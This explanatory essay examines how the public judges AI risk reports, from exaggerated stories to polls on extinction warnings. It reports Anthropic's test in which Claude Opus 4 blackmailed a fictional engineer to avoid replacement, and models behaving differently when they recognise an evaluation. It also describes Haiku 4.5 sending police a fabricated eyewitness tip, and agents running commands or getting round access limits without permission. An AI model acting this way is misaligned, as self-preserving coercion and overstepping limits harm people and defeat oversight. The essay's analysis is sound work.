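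Schneier worried about the audience. He mostly agreed with Juergen Nittner's prediction that fakes will become so easy to make and so convincing that ordinary people stop believing anything online. If that happened, people would doubt true reports as well as false ones, much as in the tainted truth effect. Commenters on Schneier's post argued at length about whether people can still tell which sources to trust, but said little about whether the agents had been plotting.

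Nobody seems to have asked people whether the 2017 debunking made them more sceptical in 2026. Kahn and Batra connected the two stories, but Kahn edits technology news and Batra ran the original experiment, so their reactions don't show how non-experts responded. The later story spread widely despite the earlier correction, which might mean that people had forgotten the correction or that most had never heard it.

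### Seeing a mind in the text

The usual explanation for such stories is that fluent language makes people see a mind behind it. Until recently only people could hold a varied conversation, so it was reasonable to take conversation as a sign of thought. Descartes considered it the only reliable outward sign. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews this tendency, known as the ELIZA effect after an early chatbot whose users believed it understood them. The paper compares the effect to seeing faces in clouds, and argues that knowing you are talking to a computer may not be enough to prevent it.

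The best-known example is LaMDA, a language model that Google built for conversation. In 2022 the engineer Blake Lemoine was checking whether it used discriminatory language, and he became convinced while chatting with it that it was sentient. According to *Artificial Influence* (2023), his supervisor dismissed the idea and put him on leave, and Lemoine went public. In a passage quoted in *Ten Years after ImageNet* (2022), Lemoine asked LaMDA about the nature of its consciousness, and it replied that it was aware of its existence and felt "happy or sad at times". Lemoine's wording assumed that LaMDA was conscious, and a program trained to continue conversations will often go along with such an assumption.

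Lemoine had technical training, so such training evidently doesn't remove the impression. He later wrote that his opinions about LaMDA's sentience rested on his religious beliefs, according to *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022). Anyone sorting public comments by the reasons people give would classify his as religious, although he began to suspect LaMDA was sentient while talking to it.

Fluent text explains well why people found the LaMDA story plausible, and fairly well why they believed the Moltbook one, but it can't explain the reaction to Facebook's chatbots in 2017. Few people would see a mind in "i i can i i i everything else". Most people learned about those chatbots from a journalist's description, in which they had "invented" a "secret" language, and the text itself was alarming only because it was unreadable. Apparently both clear English and gibberish can make a story about plotting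 machines seem plausible.

Freire and colleagues explain that psychologists treat feeling and planning as separate dimensions of mind, and people may attribute one to a machine without the other. Lemoine's claims were mainly about feelings, while the Facebook headlines and the Moltbook screenshots were about plans. Someone who believes that a chatbot is sad may want to protect it, and has no particular reason to fear it.

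### Whether human-like wording makes AI seem riskier

Freire and colleagues suspect that ordinary verbs contribute to the impression. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb "says" presents the program as a speaker. If such wording also made AI seem more dangerous, journalists could reduce false alarms by choosing duller verbs.

The wording experiments by Hou and colleagues and by Young and Carpenter give little support for this, although their readers weren't judging a report of a failure.

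The 2017 headlines changed the events as well as the verbs. "The programs' text drifted from English, so the researchers changed the training" and "the bots invented a language, so the researchers changed the training" describe the same events. "The bots invented a language and the engineers panicked" adds a panic that never happened. Based on Hou's results, I expect the first two versions to worry readers about equally and the third to worry them more. If so, avoiding human-like verbs would not fix the main problem, which is that reporters invented the experts' reaction.

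### What people wrote online

No one seems to have published a count of how many online commenters believed the stories about Moltbook or LaMDA, how many doubted them and how many were joking, though the comments ought to show this. Researchers have studied Moltbook in great detail, but they have mostly sorted the agents' posts and paid much less attention to the people reading them. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, for example, uses software to detect the posts' topics and sentiment.

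The nearest substitute is a study of Reddit posts about chatbots, *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), which classed 38% of posts as negative, 20% as positive and 42% as neutral. These figures measure mood rather than belief, so a complaint that the latest model writes worse than the old one and a fear that the model will escape both count as negative.

Individual accounts are more informative about people's reasons, though they can't show how common those reasons were. In *Moltbook*, Cooperman (2026) writes that she first took the site for a hoax, but as the coverage grew she decided that "all these tech-oriented humans could not be so easily fooled". Deferring to people who know the technology is a good rule for a non-expert, and close to Goldman's advice to see which side other experts take. It failed her because many of the experts were reacting to the same screenshots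 as everyone else, just as dozens of outlets had relied on one summary of the drone talk.

Even a careful count of comments would be hard to interpret. A cryptocurrency linked to Moltbook rose by more than 1,800%, so its holders had a reason to sound amazed in public. The hacker Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*, thought some people were deliberately "playing on the fears" of a robot takeover. Posts written for either reason would inflate the number of apparent believers. The count would also need separate categories for jokes and for comments from people who thought the screenshots were fake but the danger was real.

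People who post also don't represent the general public, and the people closest to Moltbook were an especially narrow group. All 11 owners whom Lai and colleagues interviewed were men, and eight had worked in technology.

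## A blackmail test and a false police tip: true reports from Anthropic

The stories about the drone, the Facebook chatbots and Moltbook all turned out to be exaggerated when people checked them. Two reports from the AI company Anthropic proved accurate, although readers could find reasons to dismiss both. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that, in a test, its model Claude Opus 4 had often threatened to expose a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. In October 2026 it reported that another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. The killing and the police form were real, but no detective read the tip.

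### The engineer who did not exist

With each new model, Anthropic publishes a system card describing how it tested the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 runs to 120 pages, and the blackmail is one result among many. Testers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails to read. Some emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace it, and others implied that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The testers also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. In 84% of runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

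The testers had left the model little choice but to blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When they allowed it a wider range of actions, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

The headlines left out these details. The Decoder reported in its headline that Claude Opus 4 "blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced", and Fox Business used the headline *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it*. Neither headline mentioned a test, though both articles explained further down that this was one. Someone who read only the headlines could reasonably conclude that an Anthropic employee had received a threat, much as people who saw cropped screenshots of the drone story missed that it described a simulation. Fortune (2025) was clearer, with a summary at the top that placed the blackmail in "a fictional test".

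Readers could also misunderstand the model's safety rating. Anthropic had put Claude Opus 4 at Level 3 on its four-point scale, meaning "significantly higher risk". Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) explained that the rating was largely about whether the model could help people make nuclear and biological weapons. But the rating and the blackmail made the news at the same time, so a reader could easily think Anthropic gave the model that rating because of the blackmail.

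In May 2026 The Jerusalem Post wrote that the model had misbehaved in up to 96% of tested scenarios before its release. That figure appears to come from a later Anthropic study, not from the system card. The wording also suggests that the model misbehaved in almost every situation Anthropic tried, but Anthropic measured the percentages over repeated runs of a scenario built to provoke blackmail.

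The original passage didn't necessarily frighten people who read it. Willison, the programmer who had blogged about the drone, quoted it and called the system card "so much fun".

### What a staged test can show

The simplest reason to dismiss the test is that Anthropic contrived it. Few office assistants will find news that they are being replaced and a secret about the person in charge of replacing them in the same inbox. Like the staged version of the hospital story, the test can't show how often such behaviour would happen in ordinary use, because that also depends on how often the situation comes up.

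The 84% figure doesn't measure how often the situation would arise outside the laboratory. If the same rate held there, a situation that arose once in a million working sessions would lead to less than one case of blackmail per million sessions, while one that arose once in a thousand would lead to 840. Anthropic wrote in its follow-up study that it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments. A columnist for the technology publisher O'Reilly also didn't believe that anyone had observed it "in the wild", and praised the company for its openness.

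But a contrived test can still show what the model is able and willing to do, just as opening a lock on a workbench shows that it can be opened, regardless of how often burglaries happen.

A sceptic can also object that the testers prompted the behaviour, and the prompt may explain part of the 84%. The testers told the model to think about its goals, which may well have pushed it towards protecting itself. But they did not tell it to blackmail anyone, and in the follow-up study models often behaved this way despite direct commands not to.

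The role-play objection is that the set-up reads like a thriller, and the model, like the agents on Moltbook, might simply have written what usually comes next. Anthropic has since accepted part of this objection. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as believing that the behaviour originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil". But as Kahn pointed out about Moltbook, an agent that only imitates a plot can still do damage.

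Anthropic looked into whether Claude had resorted to blackmail only because it recognised the test and was playing along. It told Claude to assess, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real, the opposite of what we would expect if it were playing along. This counts against that explanation but doesn't settle the matter, because what a model writes about its situation is an imperfect guide to what drives its behaviour.

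Recognising the test became a bigger problem with later models. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, in which Anthropic declined to report full results from its blackmail scenarios because the model had often remarked that it was being evaluated. The company did not trust that behaviour to be representative of real situations. A low blackmail score can therefore mean either that a model behaves well or that it recognised the test. I am cautious for the same reason about Anthropic's claim, reported by Gulf News, that it has completely removed the behaviour from newer models.

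Some people suspect that companies call a model dangerous to advertise its power. But O'Reilly's columnist notes that other researchers reproduced the behaviour in Claude and in other companies' models, so people do not have to trust Anthropic's motives to believe the result.

### A witness who saw nobody

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites and servers, including one that nobody had staged, by Haiku 4.5 nine months after its release. The models ran commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that should have required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on one of their own tools. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July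 and September.

The police tip came from an automated process in which Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carried them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model was told never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive", but its instructions did not rule out sending a form.

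Late on 18 July, Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form. Anthropic says that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content" and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, while reviewing old test records, and told the police on 7 October. Officers then found it in their records, where the system had marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

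This time the headlines were right about the central fact, as in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). That headline doesn't mention a test either, but the omission matters less than it did in 2025 because a real police department received the tip.

Most headlines left out that Anthropic's own process had sent the model to the page and asked it to invent something to do there. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes the New York Times describing the agents as "acting on their own". That is true in the sense that nobody told Claude to contact the police, but a reader might imagine that the model had taken an interest in a murder. *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip to police* (Sinkewicz, 2026) and *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*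 (Landymore, 2026), whose headline described the model as "Posing as a Person", use verbs that suggest a deliberate lie. Anthropic denies that the model lied deliberately, although the text was false and written in the first person.

The Associated Press story *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) mentions both the random web pages and the spam label, so people who read past the headline could learn more.

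The tip also drew attention away from the rest of the report. An AI running commands on a university's server without permission is arguably more worrying, yet few headlines were about that. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) was an exception. One likely reason is that Anthropic withheld the names of the other organisations, partly at their request, while the Philadelphia police issued a press release. Journalists had a place, a quotable sentence and an angry victim for the false tip, but hardly any details for the other cases. Readers can also understand a false witness statement without knowing what an access token is.

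### Small harm and ordinary error

The tip did almost no harm, which is the best argument for dismissing it, and Anthropic itself made that argument. The 20 visa applications that its models sent to a State Department website, one in May and 19 in August, also did almost no harm. None had been processed when the company found them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

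Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) replies that the impact was small because a spam filter in Philadelphia worked, and that nothing on Anthropic's side caught the tip. This seems right to me, so the outcome is a bad measure of how serious the failure was. But Novaknown probably overstates what would have happened if the filter had missed the tip. The police also have people who review tips before passing them on, and an anonymous note about a match to a description nobody had given would have offered a detective little to follow up. A more detailed false tip, or a few hundred of them, could have wasted a lot of time and raised a family's hopes.

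A reader might instead blame the tip on ordinary software error, since programs often misbehave when given bad instructions. Anthropic partly agrees. A summary on a Korean forum for AI programmers, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), reports Anthropic's view that clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but that people give AI systems vague tasks every day. Claude made a more mundane mistake in a related test, where Anthropic told it to fill in forms and stop before the last step. Several times it submitted them because it expected another confirmation page.

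The false tip was unusual, even if its cause may have been ordinary. A conventional program with a faulty form-filler would have sent blanks or placeholder text. Haiku 4.5 instead wrote a sighting that suited the page, in words a real witness might use, and the form provided no way to mark the text as an example.

Anthropic attributes most of the cases in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task as given. Novaknown also applies the word to the police tip, but it fits poorly there because the model had met no obstacle and its instructions allowed it to use forms. The tip looks more like carelessness about where the text would go. Calling it a case of an AI scheming against people is as wrong as calling it a typing error.

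### When a minor event is better evidence

Which report should persuade a reader more depends on what the reader is trying to judge. The blackmail test is some evidence that an AI system might threaten people to protect itself, while the false police tip is almost none. The tip is much better evidence about whether AI companies know what their models are doing on the internet, since Anthropic overlooked it for ten weeks. A staged test could not have revealed that lapse, because testers watch what the model does during the test.

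The objection that the testers built a trap is also weak for the police tip, because nobody designed the page to tempt a model into lying. The tip was also unusually easy to confirm. Police officers, who are mostly non-experts on AI, could check their own tip records without understanding language models or trusting Anthropic. The drone story had no second witness of this kind.

But that confirmation covers only one case. Rijo points out that the report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs in which the models misbehaved. One false tip in a thousand runs would be much more alarming than one in ten million. The blackmail test did produce a rate, though only for an artificial situation. According to Bot Mutiny, Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organisation that works on AI oversight, told TechCrunch that the voluntary disclosure was encouraging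 but showed the need for independent verification.

It is also a stretch to call the tip a real event without qualification. The website was real, but the task was a test, and few customers would ask an AI to invent errands on random web pages. If Anthropic's explanation is right, Haiku 4.5 wrote the tip as an exercise and sent it to people investigating a death. A sceptic can truthfully say "it was only a test" about both reports, although the Philadelphia test put a false tip in somebody else's records.

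The surveys and experiments discussed so far don't show whether non-experts find a real event more convincing than a staged one, because they measured general attitudes to AI or reactions to other texts. A poll that only compared reactions to Anthropic's two reports wouldn't settle this either, because the reports differ in more than whether the setting was real. They also differ in how dramatic the act was, how much harm it did and what else was in the news at the time.

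A survey experiment could separate these. Researchers would write four short reports in which an AI either threatens to expose someone or sends a false tip, at either a mock organisation or a real one. In every version, someone would intercept the message before it did any harm. Readers would make the same four judgements that the nurse made about the hospital story. I expect the real setting to matter most for whether they think such a thing could happen in ordinary use.

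## Why some Americans rejected the 2023 statement on extinction risk

Anthropic's two reports described things its models had already done, whereas a warning about the future can't be checked against records such as police reports. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to make it a priority to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

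Rethink Priorities (2023) estimated that 59% of US adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It polled 2,407 adults online on 2 and 3 June and adjusted the results to match the population. When it asked about support instead of agreement, 58% were in favour and 22% against. But 68% worried only a little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, and Rethink Priorities cautioned that people who agreed with the statement might not back specific policies.

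Colonel Hamilton withdrew his drone story on the first day of this poll, so some respondents had probably just read the story, the correction or both. Worry about AI had still barely changed since April. A randomly chosen June respondent had a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent, where 50% would mean no difference. Everyday worry is a poor measure of whether people think a drone could attack its operator, but two alarming news stories in one week evidently did not make the public much more anxious about AI.

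### What people who disagreed wrote

Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample of 1,101 US adults whether they agreed with the statement and why. It recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 342 of them disagreed. Lance Bush sorted their comments into themes, and David Moss reviewed the sorting and coded the comments a second time. A comment could fall under several themes. The coders counted only what people had explicitly written, so a comment that AI was nothing to worry about did not count as denying that it could cause extinction.

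| Theme | Share of the 342 | Example | Mainly disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36.0% | "It's not nuclear war bad" | importance |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown" | plausibility |
| Not yet | 21.6% | "Maybe in a few years" | urgency |
| Under our control | 8.8% | "It will only do as programed" | plausibility |
| Benefits | 8.8% | "I think AI technology should be embraced" | importance |
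| Not capable | 5.0% | "I don't think that AI can have consciousness" | plausibility |
| Science fiction | 2.9% | "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" | plausibility |
| Not physical | 0.6% | AI could not do it "without a physical body" | plausibility |

The last column is not part of the original coding, and some comments fit it badly. One person whose comment is filed under "other priorities" called pandemics and resource wars "much more realistic threats", which is a claim about likelihood.

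These percentages are shares of the people who disagreed with the statement. One early reader took the 23% to mean that less than a quarter of the public doubted AI could cause extinction, and Moss corrected this in the discussion that Rethink Priorities hosted under the study. The 23% represents about 80 of 1,101 people. Others may have had the same doubt without writing it down.

The sample was also young, and Rethink Priorities did not adjust it to match the population. Half of those who disagreed were 30 or under. In this younger half, 43.3% mentioned other priorities and 19.1% denied that AI would cause extinction. In the older half, the two reasons were about equally common, at 27.8% and 28.4%. Rethink Priorities treats these age comparisons as exploratory. If they hold, "other priorities" had such a large lead partly because the Prolific sample was young, and among American adults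 as a whole, denying that AI would cause extinction may have been just as common a reason.

### Doubting the danger and ranking it lower

About half of the people who explained their disagreement mentioned other priorities, said that AI was not a threat yet, or both. The themes that dispute plausibility cover at most 41% of those who explained, and fewer if some comments fell under two of those themes. The 26% therefore shouldn't be read as the share of Americans who did not believe the warning.

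The June poll supports the same conclusion. Only 13% of adults saw no chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Even if all of them rejected the statement, half of the people who rejected it still thought extinction possible. Some people who put the chance between 0 and 4% must also have agreed with the statement or stayed neutral, because Moss reported that they made up about 30% of the public, which is more than the share who disagreed with it. Agreeing would be reasonable, since a 2% chance of everyone dying would be a good reason to act.

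Thinking extinction likely and making AI a priority were still very different judgements three years later. In the 2026 poll by The Argument, only about 2% of voters both thought extinction by AI likely and ranked AI among their top two issues. About 4% more ranked AI that high without expecting extinction, presumably because they were concerned about jobs or something else.

The "not yet" comments are the hardest to classify. Many people wrote that AI could not cause extinction at present and seemed to think this was enough to dismiss the risk. Rethink Priorities points out that this is enough only if AI will not become capable of causing extinction soon, or if people could respond in time once it did. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had answered this objection in the press release by noting that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19", but the one-sentence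 statement contained no such argument.

These comments were also based on the AI of 2023. One person wrote that AI was "just taking information and rewriting it", and another could not get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to transcribe a text message reliably. People who gave such reasons could accept a similar warning in 2026 without contradicting themselves.

One comment under this theme is directly relevant to the cry-wolf effect. The respondent remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later", and discounted the new warning because their own had not come true. Rethink Priorities reports no theme for earlier false alarms, so few respondents can have mentioned them, although people may grow tired of warnings without saying so.

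Several people who commented on control mistakenly believed that a program can only do what someone has programmed it to do. In Anthropic's tests, models resorted to blackmail despite direct commands not to, which is evidence against that belief. Others wrote that AI would be safe as long as people regulated it or handled it correctly from the start, which is closer to an argument for the statement than against it. People who thought AI incapable of harm often cited its lack of feelings. One doubted that AI would have a reason to take over because it does not "experience actual emotion". But a system can pursue a goal without feeling anything, as Facebook's chatbots did when they bluffed while bargaining over hats.

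Among those who commented on benefits, one person wanted both to embrace AI and to control it "like nuclear weapons". Others expected the good to outweigh the harm, or disliked the gloomy tone.

### Whether the comparison produced the objection

The statement named pandemics and nuclear war, and many comments were about those two risks. "Alongside" can mean that AI matters as much as nuclear war, or only that it belongs on the same list. Someone who read it the first way could reject the statement and still be very worried about AI. The comparison therefore probably drew more "other priorities" comments than a warning about AI alone would have.

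The statement's mention of pandemics and nuclear war can't fully explain why people named other dangers as more pressing than AI, because many brought up climate change, which the statement did not mention. Americans were also more concerned about these dangers than about AI before anyone asked them about the statement. In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 adults about nine possible causes of human extinction. Two-thirds were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, 53% about a pandemic, 52% about climate change and 46% about AI. Nuclear war was still a common concern in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which 55% picked it as one of the most likely causes of extinction.

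The April poll also suggests that wording affects answers. Before YouGov named any cause, 43% were concerned about the human race coming to an end. More people, 46%, were concerned about AI ending it, though anyone worried about that should also worry about the human race ending at all. Naming a danger seems to make people more concerned about it, or readier to say so. But YouGov had run a much larger poll days earlier that mentioned fears about AI before asking the question, and the result was also 46%.

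Readers of the Rethink Priorities study disagreed about whether the statement should have named climate change. One thought that leaving it out had made the warning look right-wing and put people on the defensive. Another guessed that naming it would have annoyed some people on the right, who dislike the subject, and some on the left, who would feel the comparison belittled climate change. This reader said nobody knew which effect was larger.

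### Reasons made up afterwards

Moss cautions that people may not know why they disagreed. This makes the wording problem worse, because they could have taken their stated reason, that nuclear war is more serious, from the sentence they had just read. If they did, many would still have disagreed after someone answered it.

Only about ten people dismissed the danger as something out of a film. This surprised one reader, who had seen campaigners worry a lot about sounding like science fiction. Perhaps the resemblance puts few people off, but the low number is hard to interpret. Someone who finds the idea silly because of *The Terminator* may not be aware of that, or may prefer to give a reason that sounds more serious.

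None of the eight themes concerns the people who signed, either. Three signatories ran companies that were building the technology, which a reader could take as a sign of expertise or of self-interest. The respondents may not have known who signed, or may have thought the question was only about the statement's content. In either case, the study provides little evidence about source credibility.

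Another reader suspected that people really ask themselves what "people like me" believe, so warnings from "nerdy white men" would not persuade others. Moss replied that the survey results suggested the opposite, because women were more likely than men to expect harm from AI and more supportive of regulating it. This is a good answer about gender, but people could still be guided by what others who share their politics believe.

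### Liberals and conservatives since 2023

The 2023 figures no longer describe American opinion. In late September 2026, 73% of adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Between 2023 and September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

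Other pollsters have seen the same shift with different questions. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI (Tech Brew, 2025). *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025), a Pew Research Center report, found that the parties were level by June 2025, at 50% and 51%. In a Fox News poll of December 2025, the share of people who were extremely or very worried about AI had risen over two years by 13 points among liberals and 11 points among independents, so the change was not confined to the left.

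A gap between two groups does not show that people are using their politics as a cue, which would mean, for example, that a liberal believes the warning partly because other liberals do. This does happen on other subjects. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites research in which the public took their opinions on polarised issues from their own party's politicians and relied less on the arguments.

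But liberals could instead have become more worried because they distrusted AI companies or the government. According to Axios (2026), OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Control of the government also changed parties between those years. Early in 2026, 50% of Republicans but 29% of Democrats told YouGov that they trusted the US government to use technology responsibly. People who distrust whoever controls a powerful tool have reason to fear it more, whatever their friends believe. In both cases liberals would be judging who controls AI, which is closer to judging a source than to following a group.

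The flat line among conservatives is also hard to interpret. Perhaps few of them changed their minds, or perhaps improvements in AI alarmed some while their party's enthusiasm for it reassured others. Many may also accept that AI is dangerous but reject the proposed remedy. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on slowing it down, however, and Trump's voters in particular wanted to stay ahead of China. The nurse's brother reasoned in much the same way about the runaway hospital agent.

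Other evidence points against a political divide. In the October 2025 survey by Travis M., which Clearer Thinking published, politics did not predict overall concern, and the statistical model explained only 8% of the differences between people. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports that two-thirds of the 1,330 adults surveyed by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in 2026 thought the government had done too little about AI, with similar shares in each party. On most other issues the parties were at least 65 points apart. By contrast, local officials from different parties had similar views in 2022 and 2023 of what AI would do, but disagreed more about regulating it. On balance, politics now seems to predict who worries about extinction, but there is little evidence that people use it as a cue.

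Since 2023, nobody seems to have collected and coded new comments from people who reject such warnings. The closest later study, *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), asked 330 Americans what they feared from AI. Their answers included 144 mentions of lost jobs and 49 of AI becoming uncontrollable, and extinction was not among the themes. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) examines scepticism about AI risk among AI experts, who can check technical claims that the people on Prolific had to accept or reject without checking.

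## Warnings from inside AI companies in September 2026

Within a week in September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic in protest, one of its senior scientists publicly agreed with him, and its chief executive called on the industry to slow down. People who rejected the 2023 statement on extinction risk had written little about who signed it, but these speakers were hard to ignore. Each had different things to gain or lose by speaking, and pollsters soon asked Americans about both the danger and the people warning of it.

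### From a resignation to a call for a slowdown

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms people, and self-improving superintelligence could build better versions of itself.

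Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not call it fake. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Coxon did not think private companies should make that decision alone.

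Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked AI companies to slow down, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). In his essay he warned that large groups of AI agents acting outside human control might seize the internet in as little as six months, as CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reports. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

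Coxon and Amodei agreed less about what to do. *I Agree With Jacob*, a post by the blogger paddo (2026), compared their texts. Coxon thought a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, whereas Amodei wrote that his proposal "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

### What each speaker stood to gain or lose

Goldman's advice to look at an expert's interests is useful to non-experts because they can follow it without understanding the technology. A warning is good evidence that the speaker is sincere only if an insincere speaker would have been much less likely to give it.

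Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a speaker really fears AI. If insincere speakers would give the same warning just as readily because it helps their business, hearing it should leave the odds unchanged. But if a sincere person is ten times as likely as an insincere one to do what this speaker did, the odds rise to ten to one, or about 91%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a warning is more convincing when giving it requires personal sacrifice.

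Coxon's warning was financially costly. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that Coxon gave up his stake in Anthropic. Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, reports that Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested, or become his to keep. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

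Sceptics suspected a coordinated campaign. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that follow AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. paddo thinks this looks like an ordinary press embargo, in which a newspaper gets a story early and agrees to delay publishing it. Coxon evidently wanted attention, but so would anyone who sincerely believed AI might kill everyone. The planning is therefore weak evidence of whether he meant it.

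Coxon's resignation is strong evidence that he was worried but weaker evidence that he was right, because his expertise is open to question. He worked on making models more capable, not on making them safe. He had joined Anthropic only in July, according to a Daily Caller report that paddo cites, so he spent at most ten weeks there. Fortune wrote "3 years of working at the lab" in its headline, but correctly divided those years between two companies in the article.

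Coxon also said that the people building AI shared his fear. His colleagues could confirm this directly, since the claim was about them. Hubinger confirmed it, and two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Their agreement is weaker evidence about whether AI will kill anyone, because people who work together and read the same research can share the same mistakes.

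According to paddo, this confirmation explains why the first post had 169 million views by 13 September, when a similar resignation by OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024 had reached 6 million. That may be part of the reason, but the public also had more cause for concern in 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that summer that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The view count also doesn't measure how many people believed the post, and one person can account for several views.

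Hubinger knows more than Coxon about the risk itself. A suspicious reader could object that a high estimate makes his field look important. He also gave the figure as a personal view, not a measurement. But self-interest does not easily explain why he told the public that his employer has no plan for the most serious problem it faces. Anthropic has long presented itself as the more safety-minded company, so the admission hurts its reputation for safety, the one it most wants to protect.

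Amodei had the most to gain from a warning. It suits Anthropic's reputation for caution, and if every company slowed down, Anthropic could spend more time on safety without falling behind its rivals. In paddo's view, Amodei's statement that he agreed with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing".

Warnings by AI companies can lead to laws that the companies may not like. Senator Bernie Sanders, who was already preparing a bill to pause AI development, argued that "the very people building this technology" had admitted the danger. But any harm to Amodei from such laws was uncertain and lay in the future, while Coxon had already given up his stock, so a reader has good reason to give Coxon's warning more weight than Amodei's.

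### Whether doom sells the product

Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", so he evidently expected people to suspect one. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, gives the most careful version of this suspicion in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. Investors have put enormous sums into AI companies whose business model is still speculative. Serazio argues that the companies need to be selling the most powerful technology in history to justify those sums, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could wipe out civilization. In Serazio's account, such a warning also implies that AI can handle ordinary tasks such as work emails.

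Serazio says that the warnings of Coxon, Amodei and others help to sell AI, "intentional or not", but he accepts that the risks can be real and does not accuse anyone of lying. This makes his argument harder to refute than the claim that the warnings are a stunt, but it also gives readers less reason to dismiss the warnings. If sincere warnings also help to sell AI, a warning's effect on sales cannot show that it is insincere.

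Serazio's own research also raises a problem for the argument. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. Companies paid for advertisements in which AI organises a book club or writes a child's fan letter, which suggests that they don't think fear sells AI to ordinary customers. Polls from the same weeks, discussed below, suggest they are right, since many Americans wanted AI development to slow down or stop in response to the danger.

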